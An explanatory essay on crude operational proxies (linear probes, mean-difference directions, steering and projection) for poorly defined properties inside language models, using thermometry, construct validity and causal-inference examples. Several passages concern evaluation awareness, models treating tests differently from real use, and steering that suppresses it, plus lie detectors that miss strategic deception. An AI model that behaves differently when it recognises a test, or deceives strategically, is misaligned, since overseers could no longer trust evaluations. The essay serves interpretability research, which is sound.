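# Using crude operational proxies to study poorly defined internal properties of neural networks

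## Probes, behavioural contrasts and interventions

A crude operational proxy is a simple procedure for measuring or changing something inside a neural network. It stands in for a property that nobody can yet define well, such as believing a statement or being aware of a test. For example, researchers may average the network's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. They then shift the activations along the resulting direction and see how the output changes. They hope to learn what the property is, or whether there is a single property at all.

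Researchers look inside neural networks partly because different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a well-known example. In 2023 Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can attribute a false belief to a character. Ullman then changed small details of the stories while keeping the false belief, and the model did much worse. Its original correct answers could have come from tracking beliefs or from patterns in similar stories in the training text. An experimenter can record and overwrite every intermediate number in a neural network, which isn't possible with a child.

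### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them, and the final lists yield a probability for every possible next token. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation, written h. It has 768 entries in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and several thousand in most current models. An experimenter has to choose which layer and token to read from, and often chooses the last token because the network has processed the whole text by then.

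An activation h is also a point in a space with one axis per entry. A direction is a vector v in that space. If v has length 1, the dot product v·h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) gives the point's position along that direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a property might correspond to a direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it as the claim that an activation is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept the network is encoding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry". If activations are such sums, adding a concept's vector adds the concept, and measuring along the vector shows how much of it is present.

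The linear representation hypothesis is false for some properties. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples: some models place the days of the week on a circle, and numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. Finding a direction for one property is therefore no evidence that another property has one. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the network may represent the property linearly under a different label. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Changing the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", where "my" means the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99%.

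### Properties with and without a definition

Whether the subject of a sentence is plural is well defined. Competent speakers agree on nearly every case, and most of the rest can be looked up in a grammar book. Plurality also has an obvious consequence to check, since a plural subject takes "are" and a singular one takes "is".

Saying that a model believes a sentence could mean that it assigns the sentence a high probability, asserts it when asked, relies on it in later reasoning, or sticks to it when a user objects. A model can do some of these without the others, and nobody has a principled way to say which of them is belief. Labelling is also a problem, because in practice researchers label sentences as true or false, and those labels don't record whether the model believes them.

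An operational proxy lets researchers study a property before they can define it well, by fixing a procedure for measuring it. The idea has a precedent in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures that broke every existing gauge, argued in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are two concepts, which may share a name only because the two methods agree wherever both apply. Using a proxy commits researchers to less than Bridgman's view does, because the proxy stands in for a property that presumably exists apart from the procedure, and they expect to replace the proxy.

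Bridgman's warning about shared names still applies. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. A direction that represents one may not represent the other.

### Two ways to build a proxy

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sets out the usual steps: collect labelled inputs, run them through the model, save the activation for each, train the classifier on the pairs of activation and label, and test it on inputs it has not seen. The commonest kind is the logistic probe, which computes

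P(label = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training sets the vector w, which is the probe's direction, and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers must specify the property beforehand, so probing works best when they already have a fair idea of what to look for. This makes it awkward to use for a poorly defined property like belief.

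A behavioural contrast starts from two sets of inputs or outputs which differ, as far as the experimenter can manage, only in the property of interest. The direction is the difference of the class means,

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation over one set and μ₀ the average over the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built such a direction from only 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as ordinary use and the other as an evaluation. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out in the subtraction. Whatever else differs between the framings stays in, wanted or not. The direction then had to separate evaluation from deployment in prompts taken from four other datasets. In five of the six models it did so best in the middle to late layers, while in Nemotron3-49B a reading from the last token was close to chance everywhere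 but the first few layers.

The mean difference and the logistic probe often give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, but for honesty in Qwen it was 0.80. The two directions can differ because the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two clouds of points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a logistic probe fits all the points, so where the clouds overlap, its direction can differ from the line between the centres if that separates the points better.

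Researchers commonly evaluate a direction by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative case, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no".

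### Steering and projection

Both interventions change an activation partway through the computation and leave the later layers to carry on from the altered numbers. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + a v.

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Projection removes whatever the activation has along the direction, for v of length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h) v.

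Projecting out v makes v·h′ equal to 0 for every input, so inputs can no longer be distinguished by their position along v. This is the simplest form of erasure, and later methods do more to remove other information that might still reveal the property.

The direction that detects a property best may not be the best one to steer along. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a graded series of directions, from one close to an optimal classifier to the plain mean difference. They compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering along each one disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best detectors of true answers and of positive reviews reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' answers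 only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them did better. A study that reads a property with one direction and changes it with another may therefore be working with two different proxies. A study that uses a single direction for both is probably using a poor one for either detection or steering.

### A worked example

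Suppose a network's activations consisted of only two numbers, and four sentence openings produced the invented values below. The property being studied is whether the subject is plural.

| Opening | Label | Activation h | Score v·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs | plural | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| The cars | plural | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| The dog | singular | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| The car | singular | (1, 0) | 0.8 |

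The plural mean is (5, 4) and the singular mean is (1, 1), so d = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing d by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The last column is the dot product of each input's vector with v. For "The dogs", this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. Both plural openings score higher than both singular ones, so the AUROC is 1 on these four inputs. A natural cut-off is 3.9, halfway between the average plural score of 6.4 and the average singular score of 1.4.

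A fifth opening, "The author that the teachers admire", has activation (2, 1). Its score is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is below the cut-off, so the proxy correctly classifies it as singular, even though the plural "teachers" is closer than "author" to where the main verb will go.

Steering with a = 2 changes (2, 1) to (2, 1) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 2.2). The new score is 4.2, on the plural side. In a real experiment, the researcher would then run the remaining layers and check whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

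Projection instead gives (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32), with a score of 0. This is below even the lowest singular score, so zero is not a neutral value here. Projection also does not necessarily remove the information that distinguishes plurals from singulars. After projection, the original four points lie on a single line, with the plurals at 1.6 and −1.2 and the singulars at 1.0 and −0.6. No single cut-off on that line separates the classes, but distance from zero still does.

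### Reading, use and meaning

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on the labels being about grammar. Write "true" and "false" in the second column, with suitable sentences in the first, and every step goes through as before. What the result would mean is much less clear, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Can a probe read the property from the activations?
- Does the network use that information to produce its output?
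- Is it the property that the researchers meant?

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The first two correspond to the questions about reading and use, and require that the activations carry information about the property and that the rest of the network use that information for its task. The third is that the network must be able to misrepresent the property. All three conditions presuppose a correct label for each input, which grammar supplies.

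A probe's success in reading information from a network does not establish that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions that predict when a model will give way and flip its answer. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, comfortably better than probes trained on shuffled labels, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Removing another at 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one at 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to locate a threshold, but they show that a statistically solid probe can detect something the model does not use.

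For a well-defined property, an intervention can show quite convincingly whether a model uses it. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained a series of probes on BERT to find eight directions that carry the number of the subject. They then took each activation's components along these directions and subtracted a multiple of them. A multiple of 1 is projection, a multiple of 2 reflects the activation to the opposite side, and their strongest setting was 5. BERT chose the correct verb form in 91.7% of cases before the intervention at the eighth layer, and the wrong form in 84.6% after it. The model still predicted words other than nouns and verbs as well as before, whereas the same operation along eight random directions did enormous damage.

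This result is also strong evidence that the directions encode grammatical number, because the rules of grammar determined in advance which words should change when the subject's number flips and which should stay the same.

Belief has no such list of consequences, so for the properties that crude proxies are supposed to help with, the hard question is what a probe's direction means. A large steering effect does not answer it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports experiments in which the true answer was either 1 or 0 and a probe had supplied a direction for it. Pushing one way along this direction made the model more likely to answer correctly when the truth was 1 and less likely when it was 0, and pushing the other way did the reverse. The direction may carry the model's own estimate of the truth, which the push overwrote with a 1. It may also only incline the model towards answering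 1, whatever the model has worked out about the truth. Both accounts predict this pattern, so a stronger push or a larger effect would not decide between them.

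## The argument for testing a property before defining it well

Researchers could decide between the two accounts of the direction for true answers with a different kind of test, which doesn't require a definition of belief. They would tell the model to give the wrong digit, then repeat the push towards 1. The model should now answer 0 more often if the direction carries an estimate of the truth, but should still answer 1 more often if it carries an inclination to answer 1.

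The general case for crude proxies has four premises. Each faces an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A crude proxy captures some real difference in the network's activations. | The difference may be a surface cue, such as the length or tone of the prompts. |
| Changing the activations along that difference has observable effects. | Any large change to the activations has effects. |
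| Candidate definitions predict different effects, so the effects that occur, expected or not, count against some of them. | Several definitions may fit the same results. |
| Researchers can revise the proxy and test the new version in the same way. | After a few revisions they may be studying something else. |

If the premises hold, researchers can learn more about what a property is, or discover that it is several properties, without first defining it well. It doesn't follow that any particular proxy measures the property.

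### Why a proxy is not a definition

Bridgman's operationalism would make the argument unnecessary. If a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, then a researcher who trains a probe and calls its output "belief" has already defined belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why philosophers rejected this as a theory of meaning. If a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid. Even a belief probe that responded only to sentence length would then be measuring belief.

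The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would also multiply concepts without end. Every new set of prompts would define its own kind of belief, whereas science tries to explain many results with few concepts. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

Psychologists kept a weaker version of this view. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger was also a feeling. On the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, psychologists used such definitions as partial, temporary specifications of a concept while they investigated it.

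In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out that measuring an animal's hunger by the time since it was fed ignores how much energy it has used. This objection makes sense only if "hunger" means more than hours without food. Their paper is about tests of attributes, such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no fully trustworthy standard of comparison. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute. Cronbach and Meehl argue that defining an attribute clearly requires stating the laws that connect it to other attributes and to observations. Psychologists are still discovering those laws, so they can't yet say precisely what anxiety is. They can't wait for a good definition before doing any experiments, because they need the results to develop one.

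### How thermometers and temperature corrected each other

Scientists measured temperature long before they had a satisfactory theory of it, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Early thermometers contained different liquids. Their makers set them all to 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but between those points their readings differed. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26, according to historical data reproduced in NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

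Experiments could not easily show which thermometer was right. A thermometer's user reads the height Y of the liquid and needs a function f to convert it to the temperature X = f(Y). Finding f by experiment requires known values of X, which would have to come from a thermometer that is already correct.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should reach. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so mercury seemed best. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and checking it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

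Victor Regnault's test, published in 1847, needed less theory. It assumed little more than that a thing has one temperature at a time, and it required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0°C and another 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

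Regnault did not prove that the air thermometer gave the true temperature. His air thermometers even relied on mercury ones to make a small correction for the air in their connecting tubes. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* emphasises that he could always have varied something else, and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from imperfect knowledge and use what they learn from it to correct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the questions "what counts as a measurement of X?" and "what is X?" cannot be answered separately, and scientists refine the two answers together.

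Cronbach and Meehl used the same example fifty years before Chang. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot. They came to trust it more than their skin because observers agreed on its readings and because it made other regularities sharper, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory explained the expansion of mercury by the motion of unseen particles.

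Early attempts to measure temperatures high enough to boil mercury and melt glass are a closer example of using crude proxies. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put one furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver's melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, because anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. His objection relied on the common knowledge that a steady fire doesn't heat things in enormous leaps, and it required no definition of temperature. In a passage quoted in the NYU lecture notes, Chang says that each of the scales favoured by Wedgwood's critics was as poorly established as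 his, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

Regnault's test can be applied quite directly to activations. Two groups could write their own prompt pairs for evaluation awareness, compute a mean-difference direction from each set, and check whether the two directions rank new inputs in the same order. If the rankings differ, at least one direction is a bad measure, or the groups had different properties in mind. But thermometer makers also had melting ice and boiling water, which they could reproduce and agree to call 0 and 100, whereas nobody has a prompt that reliably puts a model's evaluation awareness at zero.

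### Surface cues

A crude proxy easily captures some real difference, because any two sets of texts differ in some way. If the prompts that describe a test are also more formal than the others, the direction may represent formality. Agreement between two directions doesn't rule this out if both sets of prompts share the flaw.

Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that every test score reflects both the trait being tested and the method of testing. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when a measure does not correlate highly with measures of other traits. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly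 with tests it was supposed to differ from.

One example is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with an obstruction box and an activity wheel.

| | Same drive | Hunger with thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Different apparatus | 0.48 (hunger), 0.33 (thirst) | 0.31 and 0.35 |
| Same apparatus | 0.83 (hunger) and 0.92 (thirst), from repeated tests on the wheel | 0.54 (box), 0.87 (wheel) |

The wheel gave highly consistent results on repeated tests, but its measures of hunger and thirst correlated with each other at 0.87, about as highly as each did with itself. It was evidently measuring mostly something else, perhaps how active a rat is in general, which the repeated tests alone would not have revealed. Across the two kinds of apparatus, the hunger measures correlated better with each other than with the thirst measures, which is some evidence that they reflect hunger. There is hardly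 any such evidence for thirst, because the thirst measures correlated across apparatus at only 0.33, no higher than the correlations between different drives.

For a network, the second trait could be recognising that a scenario is fiction, and the second method could be reading the model's written reasoning. If the directions for testing and fiction, both built from prompt pairs, agreed with each other better than either agreed with the written reasoning, they would mostly reflect how the prompts were written.

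A good definition would not have removed the problem of surface cues. Plurality is well defined, yet in the worked example above both plural openings end in "s" and neither singular one does. Surface cues are a reason to use several proxies that are very different from each other. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows only that a measurement is reliable, and it becomes evidence of validity as the methods grow less alike.

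### Effects that any large change would cause

Steering can give a network's later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so a change in the output is to be expected. In Hao and Linzen's experiment, random directions had a larger effect than the directions that carried grammatical number, so judging by the size of the effect would have favored the random ones.

Researchers can therefore answer the objection by looking for a specific effect and comparing it with the effects of steering by the same amount in other directions. Random directions are a weak control because they don't represent anything in particular, and a direction for formality could also have a larger effect than they do. A stronger control for a proxy of evaluation awareness would be a direction built from formal and informal prompts unrelated to testing.

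If a proxy passes such controls, researchers can intervene on the network to get a kind of evidence that psychologists rarely can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Psychologists have to change an attribute indirectly. For example, Cronbach and Meehl describe an experimenter who gives instructions meant to make people care more about a task, then checks whether the supposed measure of involvement rises. An experimenter can set a network's activations to any values, but this does not give exact control over the property, because it can be unclear which underlying causes an intervention changed.

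### Several definitions that fit the same results

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, the correlation should change when the threat is to the students' money instead of their marks. Anxiety would fit the results much better than ambition if the test also correlated at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, but hardly at all with their career aims.

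A sceptic can correctly reply that, logically, some third definition will always fit equally well. A failed prediction isn't decisive either. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory of the attribute is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test. The test that instructs the model to give the wrong digit has the same weakness. If the push still makes the model answer 1 more often, the direction may represent only an inclination to answer 1, or the push may have come after the layers that apply the instruction. The researcher could repeat the push at earlier layers, but that would rely on some further assumption.

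The best that researchers can do is choose tests that need few assumptions, as Regnault did, and make predictions of very different kinds. It is hard to invent a rival definition that matches palm sweat, friends' ratings and the effects of electric shocks. Researchers can also make progress by ruling out some definitions, even if they don't find the one correct definition.

A more serious worry is that definitions of a property like belief may be too vague to predict anything. Cronbach and Meehl concede that psychological theories are "crude, half-explicit formulations", but require at least some of a theory's statements to have observable consequences. The narrower definitions of belief meet this requirement. If believing a sentence means asserting it when asked, steering should change the assertions. If it means relying on the sentence in later reasoning, steering should change the plans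 and conclusions that depend on it.

Suppose that steering a model along some direction makes it say that a museum is closed on Mondays, but the model still plans a Monday visit. Asserting a claim and relying on it may be two properties that the word "belief" covers. Or they may be one property, and the direction only affects what the model says. A researcher could build a second direction from the model's plans and test whether it also changes what the model says. If many attempts failed to find a direction that changes both, the case for splitting the concept would be stronger, though never conclusive, because a search can fail for other reasons.

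### Drift from the original question

Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who builds an intelligence test out of seven smaller ones. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate with each other, while reaction time and two others correlate with nothing, so the psychologist drops those three and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Later, a block puzzle explained entirely in mime correlates strongly with the remaining four tests, and the psychologist has to reconsider that definition. Although each step follows from the data, the meaning of "intelligence" has gradually come to depend on which tests correlate, and the result may not be what anyone originally wanted to know about.

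Something similar happened with real intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists believed the score and looked for whatever had misled the teachers.

Whether a change like this counts as progress depends partly on whether the new measure can explain the old one's mistakes. The modern concept of temperature can explain why touch is sometimes misleading. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Similarly, a revised proxy for evaluation awareness should explain why the first version worked on some prompts and failed on others. If it can't, the researchers may have started measuring a different property.

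Cronbach and Meehl also insist that anyone who changes the test or the theory after a failed prediction must gather fresh data before trusting the new version. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and concludes that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Neural network researchers have less of an excuse, because they can run a new set of prompts through the same model in an afternoon, but being able to correct a crude proxy doesn't mean they will.

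Repeated revision may also fail to converge on one measure. Air thermometers agreed with each other because they all tracked a single quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to measure on a single scale and need several measures, chosen according to the purpose. If evaluation awareness is more like poverty than like temperature, improving the proxies will produce several measures instead of one, and the search for a single direction will have been a mistake. The argument for crude proxies allows for this outcome, which would itself be a discovery.

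### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the new approach in a talk the next day. The researchers choose a distant goal, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested, and then a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that would indicate progress towards the goal. They try simple methods before complicated ones. They still allow open-ended exploration, but after about two weeks they look for a task that can confirm their findings.

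The team's experience with sparse autoencoders played a large part in this. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each component will mean something. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving how well the components reconstructed the activations. He learned more once the team asked what the technique could do. Sparse autoencoders were good for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but they worked less well than linear probes and steering vectors for detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. His favourite example of a simple method is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to treat a test as a test, using what he calls "incredibly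 stupid methods".

This supports crude proxies less than it appears to, because a proxy task and a proxy for a property stand in for different things. A proxy task stands in for a goal, and is good if success at it makes success at the goal more likely. A proxy for a property stands in for something researchers want to understand, and is useful if testing it shows them what the property is. For example, a steering vector might stop a model from treating tests as tests by removing suspicion, by removing the words for suspicion, or by making the model less attentive. Anyone who wants to know what evaluation awareness is needs to know which of these happened, though someone who only needs the model's behavior to change may not care.

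Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that proxy tasks drift away from their goals. The team acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their own tasks could mislead them. Critics reply that this advice does not specify who should check, how often, or what would show that a task had stopped tracking its goal. The difficulty is greatest when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet test the task against those models.

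Critics also argue that pursuing successful interventions crowds out understanding. Research on a network's internals is slow and expensive, and under the new approach it must compete with methods that ignore the internals. The surviving projects will be those that improve the chosen metric, whether or not they explain anything. A related complaint is that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and would have done badly under a rule that required a practical goal.

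The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, though it agrees that some researchers should go on doing basic science without a practical goal. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do if a hypothesis is right, and then checking. Such predictions answer much of the criticism, because they are what Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and a wrong idea about a property will sooner or later fail such a test. The reply does not help when the task is to reduce some unwanted behaviour. A steering vector that changes what a model says about being tested but not what it does would fail that kind of task, although it would be good evidence that the two are separate properties.

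## What an intervention on a poorly defined property can show

Setting a variable and observing the result shows what the variable does only if the result doesn't depend on how it was set. Variables that summarise several others often fail this condition, and a direction for belief or evaluation awareness may well be such a summary.

### Two ways to reach medium cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) explains the problem with a simplified medical example. Total cholesterol consists of two kinds, HDL and LDL. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but the researchers know only about the total. The total is medium when exactly one kind is high. The table gives invented probabilities of disease for this version of the example and for a second one in which only the total affects the risk of disease.

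| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, if HDL protects | Heart disease, if only the total matters | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose that HDL protects against heart disease. A patient whose doctor brings their total cholesterol to medium with high HDL has a 0.1 chance of heart disease, while a patient brought to medium with high LDL has a 0.8 chance. The rate in the example's whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium could help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because the total does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which are what affect the risk. Observing untreated people would not show the effect of treatment either. Among those with medium cholesterol,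 the rate is about 0.61 because most of them have high LDL, and neither doctor's treatment would produce that rate.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either. If the trial's drug works by raising HDL, the rate of heart disease falls to 0.1 and the investigators report that medium cholesterol is good for the heart. If the drug raises LDL instead, the rate is 0.8. Each trial correctly measures the effect of its own drug, but its data don't show that the result depends on which drug was used, and recruiting more patients would not help. To say honestly what medium cholesterol does, the investigators could give both rates, weight them by how likely each way of reaching medium cholesterol is, or say "can't tell". Instead they report one rate without a warning, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading.

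Casini, Moneta and Capasso show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that methods that infer causes from correlations also go wrong. In the same example, HDL causes disease 1 and LDL causes disease 2. The two diseases are unrelated in the population. But among people with the same total cholesterol, those without disease 1 are more likely to have disease 2, because their cholesterol is probably LDL. From this pattern, a standard search algorithm would get the direction of causation backwards and conclude that both diseases cause high cholesterol.

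If only total cholesterol matters for the heart, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 chance of heart disease. The manipulation then has a determinate effect on heart disease, and the researchers can measure it correctly without knowing that cholesterol has two kinds. Its effect on disease 1 is still indeterminate, because the chance is 0.9 or 0.2 depending on how the medium total was reached. Similarly, intervening on a direction for evaluation awareness could have a determinate effect on whether a model mentions tests even if the effect on how it behaves is indeterminate.

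Intervening on a poorly defined property has a definite effect only under special conditions. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves this for averages in a linear model. If an experimenter may change the parts in any way, setting their average has a definite effect only when every part has the same effect. If the experimenter may only shift all the parts by the same amount, the effect is always definite and equals the weighted average of the parts' effects. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) doubts that the summary variables used in practice satisfy even a weak condition of this kind. A modest remedy, which *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) recommends, is to state how the intervention works, for instance by considering only diets that change HDL and LDL cholesterol in similar proportions.

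### A network with two parts to its evaluation awareness

Suppose that two numbers inside a network, a and b, make up what researchers call its evaluation awareness. The number a is high when someone will check the answer, and b is high when the scenario looks made up. The test prompts used to train a probe have both features and the ordinary prompts have neither, so the probe's score is a + b. Suppose also that each unit of a makes the network's answers 100 words longer and each unit of b makes them 100 words shorter, so the length depends on a − b.

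| Push (change in a, change in b) | Change in probe score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +100 words |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −100 words |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | none |
| (2, −1) | +1 | +300 words |

Every push in the table raises the score by 1. More generally, a push of (t, 1 − t) raises the score by 1 and changes the length by 100 × (2t − 1) words, which can be any number depending on t. The effect of more evaluation awareness on answer length is therefore undefined until someone specifies the push.

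Steering specifies the intervention by adding multiples of one fixed vector, so the result is definite but applies only to that vector. The probe's direction here is (1, 1), and steering along it doesn't change the length because the effects of the two parts cancel. A researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use evaluation awareness, when it actually uses both parts.

Probes often make poor steering directions, and one possible reason is that the property has parts whose effects cancel. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe could predict from the activations whether the coming answer would be correct. The paper tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's own weights and the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers.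 None consistently made correct answers more common. One direction, trained with a reward for correct answers, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. This result doesn't show that correctness has parts, because steering would also fail if the probe detected something the network never uses.

An intervention can mislead even when all the parts have effects in the same direction. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that the estimated effect of a total can be negative even if each part's effect is positive, because some comparisons raise the total while lowering one of the parts. If each unit of a added 300 words and each unit of b added 100, lowering a by 1 and raising b by 2 would raise the score by 1 but shorten the answer by 100 words.

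The result can also depend on whether the experimenter fixes the parts or only changes their total. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out this ambiguity for aggregate treatments in general. Overwriting a and b with constants stops them from responding to the prompt, while adding a vector leaves them responding as before. The two procedures can therefore give different results even at the same average score.

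### What disagreement between pushes reveals

Researchers don't know a and b in advance, but they can test whether pushes that raise the score equally have different effects. They could build one direction from prompts that differ only in whether anyone will check the answer, and another from prompts that differ only in how realistic the scenario is, then scale both so that each raises the original probe's score by 1. If one makes answers longer and the other makes them shorter, answer length depends on something the score doesn't measure.

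Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines researchers in the 1950s who get inconsistent results about cholesterol and infer that it has more than one component. In such cases, Dong advises replacing the variable with its parts. Keeping the total and holding one part fixed wouldn't help, since changing the total would then be the same as changing the other part. In the network, researchers would train separate probes for a and b, measure the effect of each, and predict the result of a push they had not tried, such as (2, −1). If answers became 300 words longer, as predicted, that would be good evidence that the two parts are enough to explain the length.

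Changing one property without affecting others is much easier in a network than in medicine, where few drugs raise HDL by a chosen amount and leave everything else alone. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) stresses that researchers can control a network's activations exactly. This control doesn't identify which combinations of activations are a and b, but it makes a wrong guess easy to expose.

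Results can also disagree for other reasons. One of the interventions might also make the text more formal, and formality might itself affect length. The property could then have a definite effect that the experiment failed to isolate. Dong distinguishes this from the case in which the property has no single effect, because only the latter is a reason to stop using the variable. The effect of an intervention may also depend on context. For instance, checking might lengthen answers to mathematical questions but not poems. The effects of almost all variables outside basic physics depend on context to some degree, and researchers can often deal with this by comparing similar prompts.

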